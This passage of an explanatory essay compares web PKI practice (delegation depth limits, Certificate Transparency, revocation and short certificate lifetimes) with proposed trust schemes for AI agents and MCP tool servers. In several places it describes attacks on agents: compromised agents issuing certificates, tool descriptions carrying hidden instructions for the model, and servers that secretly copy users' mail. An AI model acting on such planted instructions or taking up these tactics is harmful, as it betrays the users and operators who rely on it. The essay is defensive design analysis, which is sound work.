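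Tuecke and colleagues included an optional numeric depth, although SPKI had rejected one. A user can set it so that an attacker who takes over one job cannot use that job's proxy to start more jobs elsewhere. The two choices suit different situations. Steve knows roughly how many steps the file transfer needs and will sign a new proxy for the next task, so a wrong guess does little harm. An authority that signs a certificate for several years has to guess how organisations it may never meet will want to work.

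### Zhou's tree of agents

Zhou applies similar rules to AI agents. In Zhou's tree of certificates, people and organisations can certify agents, and agents can certify other agents they delegate work to. Agents cannot certify people or organisations. Without that restriction, a compromised agent could certify an invented company, which would then appear responsible for what other agents did.

Each certificate sets four constraints on its holder: the most sensitive tier of credentials it may use, a maximum depth, a list of permitted AI models and a maximum rate of requests. Tiers run from T0, the most sensitive and reserved for humans, to T3. When one party certifies another, the new holder's tier, models and rate may stay the same or shrink. Its depth must be strictly lower. The following chain starts at depth 3, with invented figures:

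| Holder | Depth | Most sensitive tier | Requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 | T1 | 100 |
| Assistant agent | 2 | T1 | 100 |
| Research agent | 1 | T2 | 50 |
| Mail-reading agent | 0 | T3 | 10 |

The mail-reading agent cannot certify a helper, because the helper would need a depth below zero. The research agent may certify others, but only at depth 0, and it cannot give them tier T1, which it does not have. The assistant could also have given the research agent a depth of 0. A depth of 0 is stricter here than on the web, where an authority with a limit of zero can still certify websites.

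Longer chains would take little extra time to verify. Zhou measured about 66 microseconds for a chain with two signatures and 164 for one with five, the longest Zhou considers practical.

As printed, Zhou's verification procedure rejects a chain if the child's constraints are within the parent's, so it would reject every chain that follows the rules. This line is in both the PDF and HTML versions, and the most likely explanation is a missing "not". The rule for tiers is easy to misread. A child's tier must be "less than or equal to" the parent's, but T1 is more sensitive than T2. A programmer who compared the numbers would let a T2 agent create a T1 agent, which is one of the attacks the design is meant to stop. The check has to compare tiers by how much power they give.

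A larger gap is that none of the printed steps checks the rule that agents may certify only agents. The certificate has no field that states whether its holder is an agent, although a verifier might infer this from the field that names an AI model. Zhou's software may do more than the printed version. Zhou reports automated tests against forged chains, excessive depth and agents that claim too high a tier. But Internet Explorer failed in just this way, because its code did not check a sensible rule in the standard.

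The constraints also apply to one link at a time. An agent with a limit of 100 requests a minute could certify ten others with the same limit, and together they could send 1,000 without any certificate breaking the rules. Ellison et al. described this problem of width in 1999, and agents make it more pressing because software can create ten helpers in a second.

### Other delegation rules for agents

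Three more designs from 2026 also require permissions to shrink at each step, but they differ on how many steps to allow. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents and tool servers, allows at most three delegations by default. Each one must include a written reason for auditors to review later. An agent that creates a short-lived helper gives it a new key and a token that typically expires within minutes. The default of three is open to SPKI's objection that nobody can predict the right depth, though a wrong guess matters less if tokens expire so soon.

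*AgentCap* (2026) sets a separate depth limit for each pair of agent types, and one type can delegate to another only if an explicit rule allows it. A company could let its planning agents delegate twice to research agents but never to agents that make payments. This takes more work to set up, but it lets the limit depend on who receives the power. *AgentCap* also checks at every use whether any link in the chain has been revoked, while Zhou's procedure, as printed, checks only the last certificate.

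*PCM* (2026) guards against signers' mistakes by having the receiver of a message check for itself that each grant is no wider than the one before. If a faulty signer has approved a grant that widens the permissions, the receiver rejects it even though the signature is valid. This protection relies on every receiver's software to carry out the check.

### When a tool server calls another server

All these limits apply to delegation that somebody records in a certificate or token. Suppose the search tool on the company's mail server sends the text of each message to a separate translation server. The host has verified the mail server's chain, from a trusted root through an intermediate to the server. The translation server is not in that chain, and the host may have no record that it exists.

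A depth limit of zero on the mail server's certificate would not prevent this, because the mail server has certified nobody. It uses its own access to read the messages and passes them on, so the chain of actions continues past the mail server, where the chain of certificates ends. Ellison et al. noted the same weakness in 1999, writing that a key's holder could run a service on behalf of others. They thought a lack of network connections might hinder this, but a remote tool server is always connected.

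Strict rules could make the hidden chain more common. If a certificate for the translation server takes weeks to get, a developer may find it quicker to copy the mail server's access token to that server. Both servers' requests would then appear in the logs as the mail server's. People who opposed any control on delegation in SPKI had warned about this bad practice.

Tuecke and colleagues considered adding a record of who had delegated to whom, so that a service could reject any chain that had passed through a compromised machine. They left it out because they could not agree on its contents. Some wanted only the two parties' identities, and others also wanted the full details of the delegated rights and a signed acceptance from the recipient.

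Zhou's design does include a record of actions. Both parties sign an entry for each exchange, with hashes of the input and output. An auditor can later rerun an agent's declared model on the recorded input and compare the results. Zhou shows that one gap affects everything after it. If the third of five agents in a row uses a model whose output nobody can reproduce, the auditor may be able to show that the fourth and fifth handled their input faithfully, but not that the input was genuine. A missing entry between two agents has a similar effect on the agents that follow.

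Such gaps would be common in practice. Zhou ran the same prompts repeatedly on nine models, with randomness set to zero, and compared the outputs character by character. On average, 98.7% of characters matched for the most consistent model and 16.9% for the least consistent. Zhou recommends putting the less consistent models at the ends of chains, or adding a human check or hardware attestation after them. Neither recommendation helps with the translation server, which is outside the scheme and signs nothing. The host would have to learn about it from the mail server's owner, or block the mail server from making outside connections, which is possible only if the company runs the mail server itself.

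Depth is also a poor measure of danger. A depth limit of 2 would allow a one-link chain that lets a mail server read and delete everything in a company's mailboxes, but it would block a four-link chain ending in an agent that can only read one folder for ten minutes.

For tool servers, limits on what each signer can approve matter more than a limit on the number of steps. Metere's admission design comes close to this by putting a ceiling on each signer's key. It also prevents a signer on a host's list from appointing another. AttestMCP is less protected because its example certificate has neither a CA flag nor a depth limit. This does no harm while the certificate contains no public key, since the holder cannot use it to vouch for anyone else. If an implementer adds a key, hosts will also need a rule that server keys cannot sign for other servers, and code that checks it.

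## Can public logs expose false claims?

Limiting a signer's power limits the harm from a bad signature, but somebody still has to discover that the signature exists. After the 2011 break-in, DigiNotar could not list the certificates forged in its name because the intruder had deleted records, and the owners of the affected sites had no other record to check. That year, Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates that nobody can secretly edit. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original protocol.

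### How a certificate gets into a log

The authority first sends the log a *precertificate*, which is a signed draft of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log accepts the draft only if its chain of signatures leads to a root on the log's list. This keeps out junk and makes every entry traceable to an authority. The authority can't excuse a bad entry by calling it a draft, because the protocol treats a wrongly issued precertificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate.

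The log immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is a promise, signed with the log's key, to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority copies this promise into the final certificate, which the website sends to every browser that connects.

### The hash tree

A dishonest log operator might later remove an embarrassing entry. To make removals detectable, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole list into one 32-byte hash.

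Suppose a log has eight certificates. It hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h12 = H(h1, h2). It combines the four results in the same way into h1234 and h5678, and those two into the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. Changing one character of any certificate would change the root.

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone with the certificate can then do the following:

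1. Hash the certificate to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If certificate 3 were missing, the operator would need false hashes that still produced the signed root, and nobody has a practical way to find them.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, the proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A full copy of that log would take a terabyte or more.

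A similar proof shows that no certificate has disappeared from the log. Suppose someone saved the signed root when the log had four certificates, and it now has eight. The old root was h1234. The operator supplies h5678, and the checker combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had deleted certificate 2 in the meantime, they would not match. Most log sizes need a few more hashes than this, but a log with a billion entries needs at most 31.

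An operator could still keep two trees, one for the public and one for a victim, and each would pass these tests. Comparing signed roots exposes this, because two different roots signed by the operator for the same number of entries prove misconduct. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange roots, but left the method to a separate document.

### What browsers refuse

A log is of little use if a forger can skip it, so Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. Chrome now requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must have at least two different operators. If a certificate doesn't meet these requirements, the visitor sees an error page. Honest mistakes can also lead to rejection. *CAs are issuing broken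 certificates again* reports that 16 authorities mishandled a move to new logs and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected.

The browser checks the signatures on the promises and connects without waiting for a proof from the tree. If a log's operator broke its promise, the browser would accept a certificate that the public could not see. The number of operators therefore matters, because a forger would need at least two of them to cheat. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it has had no fresh list of logs for 70 days, so a copy that goes without updates loses the protection.

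Browsers' rejection of unlogged certificates did not oblige authorities to log certificates meant for other software. According to DigiCert, Chrome's root programme has closed this gap by requiring authorities to log every website certificate from 15 June 2026. Chrome plans to go further next year by supporting Merkle Tree Certificates. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that the authority will sign the root of a tree of certificates instead of each certificate, and the website will send the browser a proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority will then be unable to issue a certificate outside the tree.

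Under these rules, browsers would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's certificates unless they were logged, and Google could have found the logged ones within about a day. The logs would also have held copies of the forgeries outside DigiNotar's servers. But a log accepts any certificate with a valid chain, whether or not the site's owner asked for it, so somebody has to read the entries and recognise the wrong one.

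### Google finds its own name

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that Google had found it in the logs. Chrome had required logging since January for this type of certificate, which names a legal organisation as well as a domain. The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

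The logs proved more useful in the following weeks. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google then found several more, using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". After a second audit, Symantec announced on 12 October that it had found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered.

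An outsider using a public log had found mistakes that Symantec missed in its own investigation. Google believed wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner. It required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, more than two years before Chrome finished removing the company's roots.

### Cloudflare misses its own address

Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, runs a public domain-name lookup service at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

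Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains the delay. The company operates logs and offers its customers a monitoring service, but its own monitoring had failed in three ways. The system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It filtered alerts so little that staff could not keep up, and because there were too many, the company had not turned them on for all its domains. Outsiders noticed the certificates first. Cloudflare misjudged two reports sent through its programme for reporting security flaws, and acted only after someone wrote to a public mailing list on 3 September.

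The response was quick once somebody understood the entries. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked the certificates that evening. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, four of them within five minutes of issuing them, and it revoked the other three the next morning. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

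Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina, and most programs that look up domain names do not require certificates to be logged. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked in any of those programs that trusted it.

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble with noise. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti describe a service that emails the owners of more than 650,000 domains whenever a new certificate appears. Most of the emails were about routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered, and one customer admitted they had stopped reading them. Cloudflare now records a hash of each public key when it generates the key, and the service sends an email only if a certificate in the log contains a key that Cloudflare has not recorded. Cloudflare's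 *Changelog* dates the change to 13 August 2026.

The log had contained the necessary entries all along, but the alert system had no separate record of which certificates should be there.

### Logs for software and for AI tools

Sigstore applies the same idea to software packages. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and uses it to sign a package. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature with a hash of the package. The developer has no long-lived key to guard and can search the log for signatures that somebody else made in their name. The entry shows which account signed which file, but not whether the file is safe to run.

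Several designs would bring such logs to AI agents, though most would record something other than tool descriptions. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes logging when someone creates, changes or revokes an agent's identity. *Right to History* (2026) describes a log of what an agent does on a computer. Metere mentions "a sigstore-style transparency log" as one possible basis for a host's list of trusted keys. The log Metere built stays with each host, so it can help the host's auditor but not a publisher whose name someone has misused elsewhere.

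Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, list 38 threats to MCP, including servers that change their behaviour after an initial audit, and recommend signed tool manifests as one of the defences. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sketches a "Tool Schema Transparency Log", a public log to which operators would submit a server's tool definitions when putting it into service. A company connecting to the server would receive a hash of the definitions during the OAuth login and check it against the log. Sohail offers this as a direction for MCP's governing foundation to consider, and has not built or tested it. Tool servers on the user's own computer don't use MCP's OAuth login, so they would need another way to deliver the hash.

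The proposal came out of a measurement in June 2025, when Sohail tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public registries and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login, which protects users' data but also kept outsiders from inspecting the tool descriptions. Another six failed to connect properly, leaving only seven that could be scanned for harmful descriptions. All seven passed, but that is too few to draw any conclusion from.

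The 83% share of servers behind a login is not a reliable figure for all tool servers, because most of the sample came from Smithery, a commercial platform that requires a login for every server it hosts. Of the 20 reachable servers from MCP's official registry, ten required a login, and the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues also found many open servers.

### What publishers and users could find

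A public log of signed claims would expose some kinds of fraud much as certificate logs do for websites. Suppose an intruder at one of AttestMCP's authorities signs a certificate in the name of the mail server at mail.example. If hosts refuse unlogged certificates, the intruder has to log it, and the server's owner, who asked for only one certificate, would see two. The log would improve on AttestMCP's pinning, which would miss this forgery. The owner could also search the log for near-copies of its name, a common trick with malicious packages.

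A log could also reveal that a server shows different tools to different people. Suppose the mail server gives most users an honest description of its search tool, but gives one company a version with hidden instructions for the model. That company's host hashes the list it received and looks for the hash in the log. If the hash is missing, the host refuses the list. If the operator has logged both versions, anyone can compare them. The operator would have to explain any difference, though a difference doesn't prove fraud, since a server may have good reason to offer its delete tool only to administrators.

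These benefits depend on hosts rejecting anything that is not in the log, as browsers do. In AttestMCP's permissive mode, an attacker could skip the log as easily as Fina could have.

The log would also need to keep out junk. Website logs do this by accepting only certificates that trace back to a known authority, and Laurie and colleagues excluded self-signed certificates until someone found another way to control spam. Most tool servers are not signed by any authority. A log could instead accept entries from verified registry accounts, but those are easy to create.

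Public logs can also expose confidential information. Web certificate logs already reveal the names of some companies' internal machines. A log of tool descriptions would reveal more, such as that a company has a tool for changing salaries in its payroll database. Logging only a hash would hide the text and still let two users compare their lists, but outsiders could not read the descriptions for signs of trouble.

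### The claim that nobody can check

Suppose the mail server is the one that secretly copies messages, and it gives everyone the same description of search, "finds messages and changes nothing". The publisher finds exactly what it submitted in the log, and each user finds the description their own host received, so all the records match even though the claim is false.

Certificate Transparency works because a site's owner knows which certificates it requested and has good reason to object to a false one. When a capability claim is false, the publisher is usually the one who knows, and the publisher wrote the claim and benefits from it. Other people reading the log have no record to compare the claim with.

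Outsiders can still catch entries that look wrong on their own. Without access to Cloudflare's records, they noticed Fina's certificates, which combined a famous address with names such as test1.hr. Harmful instructions in a tool's description are also visible in the text, so researchers could scan a full-text log for them without logging in to any server. The scan would miss a false claim written as an ordinary sentence.

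The log would become useful again once someone discovered the copying by other means. It would show when the publisher first made the claim, and the publisher could not deny having made it or replace it with a more careful one.

### What an auditor would have to examine

Auditors or researchers could expose false claims by testing servers and comparing the results with the log, but they would need much more than the log itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) matches common claims about agents with evidence that could test them, and much of it also applies to tool servers.

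An auditor of the mail server would first have to establish that the server in use is the one described. For agents, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes comparing the versions of the model, tools and controls recorded during a run with those supposed to be in force. The mail server's auditor would need the server's source code and evidence that the running program came from that code. The publisher of a closed commercial service may refuse to provide either. *AI Identity* (2026) points out a further limit, that an agent's origin and construction cannot show whether its behaviour matches what its user intended.

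The auditor would then need records of what the server did, but a server that secretly copies mail is unlikely to log this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore tests whether a log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. For the mail server, this second record could be the hosting company's list of outgoing connections. The paper acknowledges that events missing from both records will stay hidden.

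The records also have to contain the details that a rule depends on. An IETF working-group draft known as AIMS sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, which include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of a message. An auditor with only those fields could see that a server had sent mail, but not whether it had gone to a stranger. When a necessary field is missing, the auditor should treat the question of whether the server broke the rule as undecidable.

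Without such access, an auditor could place marked messages in a test mailbox and watch for their contents to turn up elsewhere. Finding them would be strong evidence against the server. Finding nothing would not show that the server was honest, because it might keep its copies unused or behave better with new accounts.

It is also unclear who would check the logs. Website owners read certificate logs to protect themselves, and even Cloudflare missed twelve entries about one of its best-known addresses. An outside auditor would have to cover thousands of servers and would have less at stake in each. Marketplaces and makers of host applications are the most likely candidates because a malicious server harms their own users, although marketplaces may also earn money from the servers they list.

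Auditors could at least make their work easy to check. Google is exploring a system that keeps the proof that an applicant controlled a domain public, so that anyone can repeat the certificate authority's check. Sohail similarly suggests that each server's registry entry include a hash of its tool definitions, a link to a signed scan result and the date of the last scan. If a server is open source and users run it themselves, others could repeat the whole audit on the same code. For a remote server, they could repeat only the tests that work from outside, which would not reveal a copy of data that never leaves the operator's machines.

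## Why was revocation so hard on the web, and how would a tool server's claim be withdrawn?

An auditor may catch the mail server copying messages, or the server's owner may discover that someone has stolen its private key. By then the signed claim about the server is already in circulation. Its signature still verifies, and its expiry date may be months away. Withdrawing the claim means notifying every host that might rely on it, and for most of the web's history browsers were bad at learning that a certificate had been revoked.

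### Lists, live checks and stapled answers

The oldest method is the *certificate revocation list* (CRL). The authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of all unexpired certificates it has revoked. The list includes its issue date and the date by which the next one will appear. To check a website's certificate, a browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and dates, and looks for the certificate's serial number.

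Geoff Huston's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (APNIC, 2026) describes a revocation list from Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates. The list dates from 22 April 2026, was valid until 1 May and contains 1,562 serial numbers. A browser that downloaded it on the first day could miss new revocations for nine days. The browser also had to download all 1,562 entries to check one certificate, and browser makers did not want visitors to wait for that.

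The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) lets the browser check a single certificate's status with the authority, as browsers did with DigiNotar's status service. The signed answers have expiry dates too. One that Huston obtained in 2022 was valid for seven days, so a "good" answer could remain valid for most of a week after the certificate was revoked.

Checking whether a certificate has been revoked takes time, and the delay depended on where the user was. Adam Langley, the Google engineer quoted earlier on the TurkTrust case, put the median at about 300 milliseconds in a post on Langley's blog, ImperialViolet (2012). In *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, Zhu, Amann and Heidemann (2016) measured only 20 milliseconds at a large research university, because most of the traffic had moved to networks that keep copies of data close to users. Mozilla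 later found a median of 100 milliseconds in Firefox.

OCSP also harms privacy. The authority learns which site the person at each internet address is about to visit. The requests usually travel unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection can learn this too.

*Stapling* solves both problems by having the website's server regularly ask the authority about the server's certificate and send the latest answer to each browser along with the certificate. The authority signs the answer, so the server cannot forge it, but the server can leave it out. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, found that websites stapled an answer to only 24% of certificates, so browsers had no reason to be suspicious when one was missing. A later extension, *Must-Staple*, let a site's owner put a marker in the certificate that tells browsers to refuse it without a stapled answer.

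### The check an attacker can block

If a browser gets no answer about whether a certificate has been revoked, it can connect anyway (*soft-fail*) or refuse to connect (*hard-fail*). In 2014 every major browser used soft-fail by default.

Langley explained the flaw in this in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). A thief who has stolen a bank's private key can use it only against people whose traffic the thief can divert, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot in a café. The thief can then also block the browser's request to the authority, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. The check therefore fails during the attack it is meant to stop, which Langley had earlier compared to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

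Some attackers can divert a site's traffic, for instance by taking over the bank's domain name records, but cannot interfere with the victim's request to the authority. Langley argued that soft-fail does not stop them either. They can staple a "good" answer saved before the revocation, and the bank will usually have recovered its domain before that answer expires. They can also get a new certificate, since authorities test for control of the domain. If the bank has that certificate revoked, they can go to another authority.

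This reasoning assumes that the attacker has to divert traffic. Langley made an exception for signed software, because someone who emails a malicious program usually can't interfere with the recipient's connection to the authority. Mutton made a similar exception for sites with deceptive names such as paypol.com, which attract visitors without diverting traffic.

Both exceptions matter for tool servers. Someone who publishes a malicious package or runs a remote server dishonestly usually has no control over the connection between the host and the authority, so a soft-fail check could stop many such servers if the host asks the authority directly. With stapling, the dishonest server would supply the answer itself and could omit it.

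### What refusing would have cost

Under hard-fail, a browser refuses to connect when it can't check whether a certificate has been revoked. This stops an attacker from getting past the check by blocking it, but it makes every website depend on its certificate authority's status service. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* warned that if all browsers did this, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage".

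Such outages were common. In the study described in APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019), 36.8% of status services had at least one. APNIC's *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019) describes a two-hour failure at the authority Comodo that also made 14 other services unavailable, because they shared Comodo's address or pointed to it. The researchers saw this failure only from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul, so with hard-fail the same website would have worked in some cities and not in others.

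Hotel Wi-Fi was another obstacle. The login page often uses https, but the network blocks the status service until the guest has logged in. A browser that used hard-fail would refuse to show the login page, and the guest could never get online. Hard-fail could also have let attackers make thousands of sites unreachable by flooding one authority's status service with requests.

Must-Staple limited these risks to sites that chose it, but it depended on web servers to collect the answers reliably. In May 2017, a faulty software update made about 80% of requests to Let's Encrypt's status and issuing services fail for nearly 17 hours, according to Let's Encrypt's *May 19, 2017* (2017). Feisty Duck's *Let's Encrypt downtime* reported that neither Apache nor Nginx, two of the main web server programs, could handle such an outage properly.

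Refusals did sometimes happen. Let's Encrypt's *Expired OCSP responses, December 12* describes about 32 hours in which the authority sent out expired answers. Visitors to some sites that stapled them got browser warnings, although the authority was at fault. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing Must-Staple certificates in May 2025. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains that browsers had never widely supported the extension, and that popular web servers still handled stapling in ways that risked taking sites down.

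### What browsers did in 2015

Revocation's biggest test was Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It let attackers steal private keys from web servers, usually without leaving a trace in the logs. Owners had to assume their keys had been stolen, and Mutton counted more than 80,000 certificates revoked in the week after the bug became public.

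In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) used 74 scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to March 2015, a period that included Heartbleed. They found about 5.1 million valid website certificates. Of the certificates that servers were using, 8% had been revoked. Heartbleed probably accounts for much of that figure, so it is not a normal rate.

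Liu and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Desktop browsers often did not check for revocation, and mobile browsers never checked. Chrome had dropped most online checks and relied on a short list from Google that covered 0.35% of all revocations.

Some browsers checked for revocation but still loaded sites they should have blocked. Mutton found that Chrome on Linux could receive a "revoked" response for one type of certificate and still show the page, removing only the green bar that marked a verified company. Firefox checked revocation only for the website's own certificate, so it accepted a site whose intermediate authority had been revoked.

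### Firefox stores every revocation, Chrome a few

Browsers have since begun receiving lists of revoked certificates in advance. Someone who controls a hotspot cannot block a list that is already on the user's computer. They could only stop it from updating, and they would have to do so for a long time.

According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the certificate authorities that Firefox accepts publish about 3,000 revocation lists totaling 300 MB, far too much for every user to download each day. Mozilla's system, also called CRLite, compresses the same information to about 300 kB a day. Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between, and refreshes its copy every 12 hours.

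The compression relies on *filters*, which are compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A filter built from the revoked certificates matches all of them, but it also matches some good certificates by accident, which would normally make it useless for blocking websites. Mozilla can also get a list of the good certificates from the public certificate logs, so it finds the accidental matches beforehand and builds a second filter to correct them. When Firefox connects to a site, it checks the certificate against its own copy of the filters without contacting anyone.

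CRLite covers all of the roughly four million revoked certificates in the logs, and every desktop Firefox user has had it since version 137. It also saves time: the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the share of checks using CRLite rose from zero to 80%.

Chrome's lists, CRLSets, are much less complete. In August 2025 they contained about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1%, and took up 600 kB. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* says they are mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency, though they also include some ordinary revocations. Google does not publish how it selects these, so outsiders have to measure the coverage, which may have changed since Mozilla's count.

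A short list would be enough if Google could pick out the dangerous revocations and skip the routine ones. Langley wrote in 2014 that this had been the plan, but that authorities mostly had not given reasons for their revocations. About half of all revocations still come without a reason, and Mozilla argues that some of the certificates' owners probably had a security problem they did not want to advertise. On that evidence, Firefox's approach is safer. Chrome's list does have one advantage over relying on authorities, because Google can block a certificate before the authority has revoked it.

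Both systems still depend on the authorities for most of their data. In June 2026, a database fault at Let's Encrypt temporarily left recent revocations out of its published lists, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026). A browser with a perfect copy of those lists could still have accepted the revoked certificates that were missing from them.

### The end of OCSP and the move to shorter lifetimes

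Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who had asked about which site, but a court could have ordered it to. The service had also become expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's certificate authority planned to follow but postponed the change to May 2026 because some customers' software still relied on OCSP (Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025)).

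The industry is also shortening certificates' lifetimes, so that revocation matters less. In April 2025 the forum that writes the common rules adopted a timetable for this. All four browser makers and 25 authorities voted for it, five authorities abstained, and nobody voted against. Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the steps:

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime allowed |
|---|---|
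| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues for shorter certificate lifetimes because revocation needs several parties to act, and they often act late or not at all. Expiry doesn't depend on a message that an attacker could block, because the browser compares the date in the certificate with the clock.

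Huston doubts that a 47-day certificate lifetime will help much, because attackers now do their damage within minutes or hours, and cutting a lifetime from 90 days to 45 still leaves them plenty of time. The objection is fair when a thief uses a stolen key at once, but weaker when the thief uses it quietly for months, because the shorter lifetime cuts that use off.

Let's Encrypt already offers something closer to what Huston wants. Since January 2026, any customer has been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, or just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* says there are no plans to make this the default, because many customers have not fully automated their renewals. The default lifetime will instead fall from 90 days to 64 in 2027 and 45 in 2028 (*Upcoming Changes to Let’s Encrypt Certificates*).

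### How AttestMCP would withdraw a certificate

AttestMCP's authorities would share revocation lists. They would revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency, such as the takeover of a publisher's registry account, and within 24 hours otherwise. Maloyan and Namiot describe the delivery as "CRL distribution via OCSP stapling with 1-hour refresh" and name Let's Encrypt as an example of the established practice they follow.

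Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service about five months before AttestMCP appeared. The service's responses had been valid for days, so an hourly refresh would be much stricter than the system it was modeled on. AttestMCP also mixes two methods in its description, since stapling delivers the status of one certificate, not a list.

The volume of work would be manageable. Maloyan and Namiot count more than 5,000 community-built servers, so a new answer for each one every hour would mean about 120,000 answers a day, far fewer than Let's Encrypt handled. The design does not settle the harder question of what a host should do when the answer is missing. If hosts accept the server anyway, a thief with a stolen key can leave the answer out. If they refuse, an outage like the one at Let's Encrypt in 2017 would cut off most servers after an hour and keep them off for the rest of the day. Websites whose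 answers lasted a week had far more time to recover.

An implementer would have other gaps to fill. Web revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, but AttestMCP's sample certificate doesn't have one. A list could use the server's name instead, but this would also block the replacement certificate that an honest owner needs after a theft. Servers on the user's own computer couldn't staple an answer, because they have no TLS connection to staple it to.

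The four-hour promise also requires people who can judge a report at any hour. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that this burdens a community that relies heavily on volunteers. Since the industry's first common rules, web certificate authorities have had to revoke some kinds of certificate within 24 hours, but according to the CA/Browser Forum's ballot they still do not do so consistently.

### 335 days or six

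Suppose an implementer adds the mail server's public key to AttestMCP's 365-day sample certificate. If someone steals the matching private key on day 30 and no revocation reaches the hosts, the thief can pose as the server for another 335 days.

The table compares this with a 160-hour certificate. Where revocation works, the table allows four hours for the authority to act and another hour for the thief's last "good" answer to expire.

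| When the owner notices the theft | 365-day certificate, revocation works | 365-day certificate, revocation never arrives | 160-hour certificate, no revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 1 day 5 hours | 335 days | At most 6 days 16 hours |
| After 30 days | 30 days 5 hours | 335 days | At most 6 days 16 hours |
| Never | 335 days | 335 days | At most 6 days 16 hours |

Revocation works better than the short lifetime only if the owner notices the theft within about six days. Key theft often goes unnoticed for longer, as Heartbleed showed, because copying a key leaves the original in place.

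The six-day figure holds only if the server gets a new key with each certificate. Langley suggested in 2011, in a passage that Huston quotes, that a site could renew its certificate every few days and keep the same key. This saves trouble, but because certificates are public, a thief who had the key could collect each new one and keep impersonating the site. Even changing the key each time would not stop a thief who still had access to the server, because they could steal the new keys as well.

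Short lifetimes also need automatic renewal. A server would need at least 55 certificates a year, or about 110 if it renewed each one halfway through as a precaution, which is too many to handle by hand. A company with a hosted mail server could automate this easily, since the web already has software for this kind of renewal. But a volunteer who published a calendar tool two years ago and has moved on would not set it up, and the tool would stop working for everyone within a week. Some users might count that as a benefit, because nobody is fixing security flaws in an abandoned tool.

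The server would also depend on the authority staying in operation. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours after finding a fault in its own cross-signed certificates (VPN Central's *Let’s Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*). A server that renewed halfway through a 160-hour certificate would have had 80 hours left, enough to outlast both this stoppage and the 17-hour outage of 2017. If an authority were down for a week, the certificates of all its servers would expire.

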